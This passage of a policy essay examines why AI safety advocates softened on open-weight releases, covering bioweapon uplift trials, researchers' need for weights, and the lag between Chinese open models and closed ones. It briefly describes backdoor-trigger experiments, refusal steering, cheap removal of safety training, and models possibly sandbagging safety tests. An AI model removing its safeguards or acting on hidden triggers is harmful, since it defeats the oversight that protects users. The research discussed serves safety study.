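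Most importantly, the studies tested models from 2023. Anthropic warned that year, in a passage 1a3orn quotes, that the risk might become real in two to three years. Studies of GPT-4 could not test that forecast, which was about the models of 2025 and 2026. They refuted the claim that the danger had already arrived, but the most careful opponents of open weights had not said that.

### The marginal-risk framework

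Kapoor and colleagues turned complaints like 1a3orn's into a procedure in early 2024. The six steps appear in summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness at Columbia University. Anyone who claims that an open model creates a danger should:

1. specify the threat, including who would do what to whom;
2. assess how much of that risk exists without open models;
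3. assess the defences that already exist;
4. show evidence or analysis of the extra risk that released weights add;
5. assess how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps overlap with 1a3orn's two principles but also cover defence. Even if a model helped amateurs design a pathogen, the marginal risk might be low if every DNA synthesis company refused to make it, but would be much higher if only half of them screened their orders. The studies by RAND and OpenAI addressed the second and fourth steps for models of their time, and neither estimated how well defences would work.

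Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to determine how much marginal risk open models pose for biological weapons. They did find a low marginal risk for automated discovery of software flaws, and people on both sides have blurred the two findings. Open models could help terrorists a great deal even if there is no good evidence that they do.

The right policy in the meantime depends on who should bear the burden of proof. People who think the benefits of openness are large and certain will want evidence of harm before restricting it. People who fear a pandemic, and who know that nobody can recall released weights, will want evidence of safety first. A finding of "insufficient research" supports the first group's policy, and it was well received in government, where NTIA declined in 2024 to recommend immediate restrictions on open weights. But people who already feared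 future models could accept the finding without changing their estimate of the risk.

### The evidence turns in 2025

By mid-2024 researchers had begun to ask whether models could help with hands-on laboratory work as well as written tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard procedures such as keeping cells alive outside the body.

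Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, gave more reason for alarm. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which received particular attention, uses questions written by experts to test specialist knowledge and short practical problems in virology. By then the best models were beating human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory procedure design and troubleshooting of failed experiments. The addition of troubleshooting was worrying because critics had argued that terrorists lack this kind of practical know-how and cannot get it from textbooks.

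The companies then changed their assessments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. It called this a precaution, because it had not established that the model was dangerous but was no longer confident that it was safe without them. In June Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" risk level in its safety framework. The main concern was misuse by people with little scientific training. OpenAI said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient. In July it gave the "High" rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

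Anthropic's decision drew partly on its own controlled trial. According to the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude's help as with the internet alone. Like the 2024 studies, this trial tested plans on paper. Both companies' decisions were still judgements about how much doubt a company should tolerate, and outsiders could only partly check them, a complaint 1a3orn had made about Anthropic in 2023. A company also has some interest in describing its products as formidable. But stricter safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists, so Anthropic and OpenAI had reasons not to impose them lightly.

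The decisions had an awkward implication for open weights, since a publisher could not enforce such safeguards on an equally capable open model after releasing it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benchmark scores carried over to work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous conversations, so the trial is a better guide than the RAND study to what an open model of the same ability would offer.

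Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave each person a goal but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used an AI model.

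The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models made no detectable difference on this measure (p = 0.759).

Other measures leaned towards the models:

- In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions the gap was 79.7 to 62.5 per cent, and it was significant.
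- The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which deserves less weight than the main result because they devised it after seeing how few people had finished. This analysis estimated that access to a language model makes success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models hindered people, to 2.62.

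The chat logs help explain the gap between the models' benchmark scores and novices' results in the lab. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. Novices usually could not spot these errors, though a trained virologist might have. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single language model. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

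Like its predecessors, the trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the three tasks, but far fewer did. At the success rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

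This limits how far the result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a researcher gave a 70 per cent chance to models doubling a novice's odds and a 30 per cent chance to their doing nothing. A trial like this would find nothing 64 per cent of the time if models double the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if they do nothing. After a null result, the researcher should therefore lower the 70 per cent to about 61 per cent. Someone who had given the same 70 per cent chance to a tripling should lower it to about 40 per cent. The trial counts substantially against the largest predictions for mid-2025 models, but only weakly against moderate ones.

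The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. In other respects the trial may understate the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and the models dated from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who expects AI agents to run specialised biological software for people and explain the results in plain language. The article adds that the danger depends on which people the tools help most. The average result for 77 volunteers, mostly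 undergraduates, is weak evidence of how much the tools would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

There appears to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence is more than a year behind them.

### Dates and stated reasons

The order of events does not seem to fit the idea that the null results persuaded people. If they had, one would expect softer statements to follow the January 2024 studies and mention them.

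| Period | Evidence on biological uplift | Softer or mixed statements on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Gopal and colleagues warn about future models; *Propaganda or Science* attacks the evidence | Marks would release models once defences exist |
| 2024 | Mouton and colleagues and OpenAI find no significant uplift | Ngo wants a fixed disclosure period, if open models catch up |
| 2025 | Benchmarks favour models over experts; Anthropic reports uplift in planning; Anthropic and OpenAI tighten safeguards | Toner rejects permanent nonproliferation; Greenblatt accepts release |
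| 2026 | Hong and colleagues find no significant gain on their main outcome | Alexander is neutral and will not campaign |

Marks wrote before either controlled study appeared and designed his scheme for dangers he expected from later models. Ngo wrote six months after the null results and still feared that attackers would outpace defenders.

Greenblatt's position fits this explanation worst. He wrote in June 2025 in response to the new evidence of danger, weeks after Anthropic had announced its precautions. His argument for accepting release assumes that open models will significantly help amateurs. Small uplift would make release easier to defend, but he doesn't rely on that, so his conclusion would stand without the null results.

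Toner disagreed with the remedy, not the estimate of danger. Alexander wrote six months after Hong and colleagues published, but he did not cite a low risk of misuse as his reason for neutrality.

The weak findings may have influenced people indirectly. After 1a3orn's post, advocates who led with bioweapons could expect to be asked for the control group, and some may have decided to say less. People who joined the community in 2024 would also have seen the null results before the alarming benchmarks of 2025. Neither effect would leave much trace in print, so we can't tell from the published record how large they were. After 2024, those who did publish their reasons for taking a softer view believed the biological danger was real.

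## Did researchers soften because they need open models for their own work?

Greenblatt accepted the release of models that could help bioterrorists. One of his main reasons was that open weights help people outside the AI companies do safety research, which lowers the risk of AI takeover. Researchers who work with open models are well placed to judge this claim, but they also have a motive to believe it, because they would lose their tools if governments restricted release.

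### What safety researchers do with weights

Anyone with an account can do a good deal of safety work on a closed model, such as testing whether it gives dangerous advice, by sending it prompts and studying the answers. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt lists three things that open weights add: access to the model's internals, freedom to fine-tune it in any way, and versions that do not refuse requests.

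A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer on the way from a question to an answer. Someone with the weights can record and change these numbers while the model runs. For example, researchers can make a steering vector for refusal by running the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, averaging the activations for each group, and taking the difference. Subtracting this vector from the activations makes the model refuse less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

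Single activations are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number is involved in many concepts. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on activations from a large body of text. It might expand 2,000 activations into 16,000 values, only a few dozen of which can be nonzero at once, and then try to rebuild the original 2,000 from those few. If this works, many of the 16,000 values each respond to one recognisable concept, such as legal language or errors in code. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters (individual weights) by mid-2024. Training the autoencoder requires activations in bulk, which companies do not normally give to customers.

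When researchers can freely fine-tune a model, they can build a faulty one on purpose and test whether a safety method fixes it. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Narmeen Oozeer, one of its co-authors, and others. Oozeer's team took a half-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger. They found a steering vector that almost entirely stopped the trigger from working. They then used a small translating network to transfer the vector to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

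Other recent work uses similar models. In 2025, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, and the vectors worked as well as ones made for the larger model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how models count characters, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma (Google's open family) models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

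Models that do not refuse are mainly useful for measuring danger. OpenAI could use one in its 2024 biology study because it owned GPT-4, but outside researchers usually need open weights to get one.

Some of the strongest evidence against releasing weights has also come from research on open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to frontier models, cites several cases. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for under $200, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, so this kind of research does not always need weights, though it is much cheaper with them.

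### Beren Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher, argued in November 2023 that almost every open release so far had probably been good for alignment and for humanity. He said his opinion had been slowly shifting that way over the year. He is one of the few people who documented their own softening as it happened, and his main reason was research.

Millidge expected alignment to come from a long series of practical improvements rather than a single theoretical breakthrough. This work needs many people who can take models apart and alter them. He guessed that even the largest companies had no more than about 50 people each on interpretability and alignment, or a few hundred across all companies. Academics and hobbyists outnumbered them many times over. They also tried a wider range of ideas, because company teams work on a few big projects and watch one another closely.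 He granted that company researchers might achieve more per person and could exploit a good idea faster.

He imagined that a decree in 2019 had banned anyone from publishing another large model. Google's BERT would have been the last open language model. Researchers could still have studied it and some image-recognition networks, but not GPT-2, Llama or Stable Diffusion. Almost all recent interpretability work on language models would not have happened, including the early work on sparse autoencoders, to which small groups outside the companies contributed heavily.

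He also thought a ban would hurt alignment more than it hurt progress in AI capabilities. Businesses can build most products through an API, and companies have commercial reasons to train better models whether or not anyone publishes weights. But interpretability research requires access to a model's internals almost by definition.

He would have changed his mind if open models had begun to advance the frontier themselves, or if someone had openly released code for agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. His whole argument also depended on open models trailing the leading companies by a significant margin, though he didn't say how large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at "only several months", so it is unclear whether his condition still holds.

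Millidge's thought experiment weakens the 2023 case less than it seems to, because GPT-2, Llama and Stable Diffusion already existed and Seger and colleagues were warning about later models. Someone could agree with Millidge about every past release and with Seger and colleagues about a much more capable future one. His condition about the lag comes close to this position.

He was also less worried about misuse than they were. He expected ordinary law and regulation to deal with scams and propaganda, and thought existential risk came mainly from misaligned agents. A reader who fears engineered pandemics would give misuse much more weight.

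### How many researchers use open models, and which ones

Nobody appears to have counted how much safety research uses open weights. The available counts cover AI research, or science as a whole.

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a CSET report by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), comes closest to showing what researchers need weights for. They reviewed highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned at least one of eight open model families, and found 258 cases in which the work required access to weights. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models, where researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Researchers using open models did seven other kinds of work. Five were impossible without weights, and the other two, fine-tuning and examining internals, were mostly impossible without them.

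This supports Millidge's claim that alignment research needs access but complicates his claim that restrictions would spare capabilities research. The five uses that strictly require weights include compressing models, combining them, extending their initial training and testing how they run on particular hardware. These mostly help people make AI cheaper or more capable. Greenblatt counted help for outside capabilities research as a probable downside of open release, so counting papers overstates the research benefit.

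*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When researchers changed something inside a model and recorded the effect, they mostly used open models. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most studied language models. A scoring program ranked the papers by relevance and a language model extracted findings from the top ones, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any exact share.

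Chinese models have become much more common in a short time. In the CSET sample, the two Qwen generations accounted for only 17 of the 258 cases, against 108 for Llama 2 and Llama 3, though the selection method makes this a poor measure of market share. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research. The table gives his results for the first half of 2026. Papers that use several model families are more likely to be about AI itself than papers that use one, which are more likely to apply it to another subject.

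| Open family | Developer's country | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | United States | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | United States | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | United States | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | China | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

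Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in papers that relied on one model family. In papers that compared several families, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi alone made up about 44 per cent. Much of this use came from researchers in China. Among single-family papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open model and 18.5 per cent used another open model. AI safety researchers at Western institutions may therefore depend on Chinese models less than the overall figures suggest.

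The figures are also weak evidence of what researchers believe. Dunivin attributes the choice of model to cost, performance, language and local platforms as well as any commitment to openness. Someone who downloads Qwen because it is free and fits on the lab's hardware has not taken a position on whether publishing it was wise.

### Do researchers need the largest models?

A commenter under Greenblatt's post accepted that open models help safety research but doubted that the biggest ones did. They had looked for safety work using the weights of R1 and V3, DeepSeek's large models, and found hardly any. People were instead using an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

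A developer can publish the best small model without publishing the best model of any size. The commenter expected small models to become useful to bioterrorists somewhat later than large ones. Developers could also remove virology from a small model's training data with little loss, since customers who want broad knowledge choose a larger model anyway. On this view, the community could oppose the release of frontier models and still keep most of the research benefit of open weights.

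Greenblatt replied that people did use Llama's 70-billion-parameter version, which was not so far from the frontier, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models. He expected large open models to become more useful to safety researchers as the software for working with them improved. But he called this uncertain and saw a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter for research.

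More than a year later, the evidence still mostly supports the commenter. Most of the models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which suits researchers with one or a few graphics processors. The largest model in the April 2026 character-counting study had 9 billion. Barez and colleagues still list scalability as an open problem in interpretability.

Cost is an obvious reason. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 18 gigabytes and fits easily on the card used for the character-counting study. Kimi K3, which Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 59 such cards even at one byte per parameter, and recording activations would take more memory. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that a compute-intensive open model may be out of reach for many researchers even though anyone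 may download it. Across science as a whole, the average model that developers built by 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

Greenblatt's prediction may be coming true in some places. DeepSeek and Kimi models now appear in many comparison papers. But Dunivin's counts do not separate DeepSeek's large models from the small ones that imitate them, or papers that worked on a model's internals from papers that only prompted it through a hosting company. Researchers who only prompt a model could often use a closed one instead.

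How much this matters depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues say they do, because models of different sizes come to represent concepts in similar ways. The experiments they cite are encouraging, but tested steering vectors only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) warns that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers release them for their own commercial or scientific purposes.

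If findings from small models carry over to large ones, small releases are enough, and researchers lose little when a company withholds its largest model. If they don't, open frontier models could be very valuable, but researchers would have to start using them in earnest, and much of the existing work on small models would be worth less than its defenders claim. The research people actually do is therefore a good argument for releasing small models but only a weak one for releasing frontier models. This distinction won't last forever, because small models keep improving.

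### Could companies grant access instead?

Greenblatt wrote that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Under structured access, an approved researcher could read a closed model's activations or fine-tune it freely on the company's servers.

Companies have offered much less than that. Miller and colleagues found that some APIs allow limited fine-tuning and a little examination of model internals, but not customised training or detailed examination. They see no technical barrier to wider access. Companies hold back because it could expose their intellectual property and weaken them commercially. A company can also retire a model while people are still studying it, which makes their results impossible to replicate.

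Partial access can also undermine the results. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the conclusions of many experiments depend on assumptions that researchers can currently justify only for open-weight models.

Upadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that would suit the commenter under Greenblatt's post. Any company that deploys a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would be trained on the same data and then taught to imitate the large model. It would be 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's size, so a trillion-parameter model would have an analog of 5 to 50 billion parameters, about the range researchers already use. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost under $100,000.

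This would let outsiders study a close relative of the models that companies sell, which Llama and Qwen are not. It would not help with dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. For example, a version a hundredth of the size may be too weak to deliberately underperform on safety tests. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wants universities to build and study leading systems without relying on proxy models or API access. He also argues that open weights are not enough, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour back to its training data if the developer keeps the data private.

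Governments can also cut off structured access. Stanford HAI reports that the US government forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline under an export-control order. A lab whose research depended on them would have had to stop that work, whereas nobody can withdraw a model the lab has already downloaded.

Structured access could replace much of what researchers get from open weights, but companies have not offered enough of it. Greenblatt's reasoning suggests that opponents of open release could weaken the research argument by pressing companies for better access.

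### Telling a good reason from a bias

People may defend open models because the models produce safety knowledge, because their careers are built on them, or both. A biased person can still be right, and the evidence that some safety methods require weights does not depend on anyone's motives. Bias would affect how much researchers value those methods. That effect is hard to measure, but it matters a great deal when the methods' value is weighed against expected deaths.

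One test would be to ask safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how much they value open models for research, since their employers can give them access to the internals of frontier models whether or not anyone publishes weights. If they valued open models as highly as academics do, the academics' need for tools could not be driving the estimate. If they valued them much less, the academics might be biased, but so might the staff. Another commenter under Greenblatt's post, from a technical field outside AI, found it suspicious that the leading companies and employees with large shareholdings agreed that open-source AI meant mass death.

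Public statements by company insiders do not settle whether researchers softened because they need open models. Ngo took a mixed view while he worked at OpenAI, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has continued to warn about open models. People who have moved between universities and companies would be more informative if they had written about open weights before and after the move. Government testers who have deep access to closed models and own no shares in the companies would also be more informative.

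Another sign is whether someone's support for open models has limits that match the reason they give. A researcher who mainly wanted to protect their tools would have little reason to say when open releases should stop. Millidge named two developments that would change his mind. Greenblatt said that better access would shrink the benefit, and that release would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive on their own. Stephen Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about his work on safeguards, said that open models "enable a lot of safety research" but spent most of the talk on their dangers. All three seem to be weighing evidence more than protecting their own research, although people who publish careful arguments are probably not typical.

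Research needs explain Greenblatt's position better than the weak findings on biology do. Without the research benefit, his case for accepting release would rest mostly on public awareness of AI's capabilities and risks, though he might still not have advised a campaign against it because of the political downsides. Toner and Alexander don't depend on open weights for their work and gave other reasons for their views.

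Seger and colleagues had already granted in 2023 that interpretability research requires full or nearly full access to models. For most people, this need can explain a later change of view only if something made it more important, such as better open models or an influx of researchers who had learned to do research on Llama and Qwen. A survey of when researchers joined the field and which models they use could detect such an influx.

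## Did Chinese releases remove the point of restraint?

By 2026 researchers were using Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other open family, and Western safety advocates have little influence over the company, which is based in Hangzhou. That suggests a simple reason the safety community softened. If Chinese companies will publish dangerous models anyway, an American company that withholds its own may protect nobody. This substitution argument resembles 1a3orn's principle about information people can find elsewhere, except that the other source is a rival's model instead of the internet.

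### What one company's restraint is worth

Suppose a model would do harm at a rate of h per month if anyone could download it, and society needs T months to build defences that end the harm. If the company publishes today, the total harm is hT. If it withholds the model and a rival publishes an equivalent L months later, the harm starts L months late, so the company has prevented hL. If no rival ever publishes, it has prevented all of hT. With p as the probability that a rival publishes, the expected harm prevented is

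h × [pL + (1 − p)T]

People who make the substitution argument believe that the lag, L, is short and that the probability of a rival publishing, p, is close to 1. Suppose the lag is 5 months and defences take 36 months to prepare. If the rival is certain to publish, restraint prevents 5 of the 36 months of harm, or 14 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back, restraint prevents 8.1 months on average, or 23 per cent. At even odds it prevents 57 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back therefore has the same effect as about three extra months of lag.

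The formula assumes a constant rate of harm. If attackers need time to learn to use a model, delay prevents more harm than the formula implies, because it removes the months when they would have been most skilled.

L also differs between companies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored 140.8 on this index. Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored 145.8 eleven days earlier, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept little out of anyone's reach. By contrast, a company that published the best closed model in the world would give up the whole lag.

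The argument is also partly circular, because every developer can point to the others. A Chinese company could have cited gpt-oss as readily as OpenAI could have cited Qwen. If they all reason this way, each raises p for the rest.

### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The argument was weaker in 2023, when the best-known publisher of open weights was Meta, an American company that campaigners could lobby. Open models were also slow to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML benchmark, found that an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3, took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published R1 only four months later.

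Webster (2026) recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that many observers then expected the Chinese government to stop such releases. They continued. In June 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that it was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks, and that users considered it the first open Chinese model reliable enough for everyday programming. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to The Wire China, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for building web pages. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

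A lead on one leaderboard says little about the overall lag, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### How long the lag is

Epoch AI compares models on its general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests of how well models hack. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a third estimate, using an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis.

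| Source | What it compares | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
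| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

For each day in its 2026 window, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

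Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of GPT-5, then eight months old, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The margins of error for Kimi and Gemini overlap a good deal, so they can be counted as level under a generous test but not under a strict one.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

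AISI's short tasks test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, while its long tests require a model to break into a simulated network and work through it step by step. GLM-5.2 got about as far into one 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5 had. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older, so the headline range of four to seven months does not cover every result. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

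Epoch's estimate of the lag grew from three months to four, while AISI's shrank. These results are compatible because Epoch measured general ability and AISI measured hacking, over different periods. AISI warns against applying its result to other fields, and nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for help with biological weapons.

### What a few months can buy

In a hypothetical case, a new closed model finds a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use. The company that owns the model tells the software's maker, which needs a month to write a fix. Each month after that, half of the hospitals that are still exposed install it. If an open model that can find the same flaw appears at the same time as the closed one, all thousand hospitals are exposed. If it appears four months later, 125 are still exposed. After seven months 16 are, and after ten months two are.

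Now suppose the defence is a law requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and that passing and implementing it takes two years. The law would not be in place after four months or after seven, so the lag postpones the danger without reducing it, unless a government uses the warning to move faster. The value of a few months depends heavily on what defenders need to do in that time.

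Defenders also need to know what is coming. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If open models trail by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November. But AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defence, which is one way to use the lag.

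### Toner's case against nonproliferation

Toner set out the best-known argument for living with short lags in April 2025. It starts with the cost of training, which keeps rising for the best model in the world but falls quickly for any level of ability that a model has already reached. A laptop with a good gaming chip can often do a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier.

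She therefore separates watching the frontier, which a government can do by tracking a few enormous computing clusters, from keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists, such as the ability to engineer smallpox in a garage. The second goal requires controlling more people and machines each year as the ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Such controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

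AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on tasks that both models solved every time. Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. Seger and colleagues had cited falling costs in 2023 as a reason to worry about open release. Toner agrees that falling costs are a reason to worry, and concludes that permanent control will fail.

She proposes instead treating the lag as an adaptation buffer and using it to prepare. For cyberattacks, that might mean training the operators of power grids and water systems and building defensive tools with the best models available. For biology, it might mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. She also supports modest efforts to lengthen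 the buffer, including the existing practice of companies keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later.

One objection is that the buffer is too short, since a universal flu vaccine will not be ready in four months. Toner partly answers this by counting the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be well before any model has it. In April 2025 she thought that point had already passed for models that help novices make known pathogens. But foresight helps only if governments act on it, and she admits that she does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also notes that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

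A supporter of Hendrycks's strategy could add that a short lag makes delay more valuable, because adding four months to a four-month buffer doubles the time for preparation. Toner can accept this, since she favours limited delays, so the disagreement is mostly about how long a delay governments should seek and how much surveillance they should accept to achieve it.

A harder objection is that preparation may only reduce the damage if, as Ngo feared, attack outpaces defence for some weapon. Toner claims that her strategy is a better use of effort than trying to stop the spread, not that it will prevent every catastrophe. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her essay therefore gives people who mainly fear loss of control little reason to relax about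 open weights.

### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

Chinese releases are choices by companies that Beijing can overrule, though the substitution argument treats them as inevitable. Webster infers from the government's inaction that officials did not find the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. Open releases have suited officials by putting Chinese technology into workflows around the world and challenging expensive American products. They also bring attention and investment to startups that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

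In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world must encourage open source. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. He thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. He believes a cyber threat to China's own interests could trigger a change in policy. He considers a revolt by dissidents with open models much less likely, since Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts.

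On 16 October 2026 the government took a step towards control. China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

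- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did by October, including Kimi K3.
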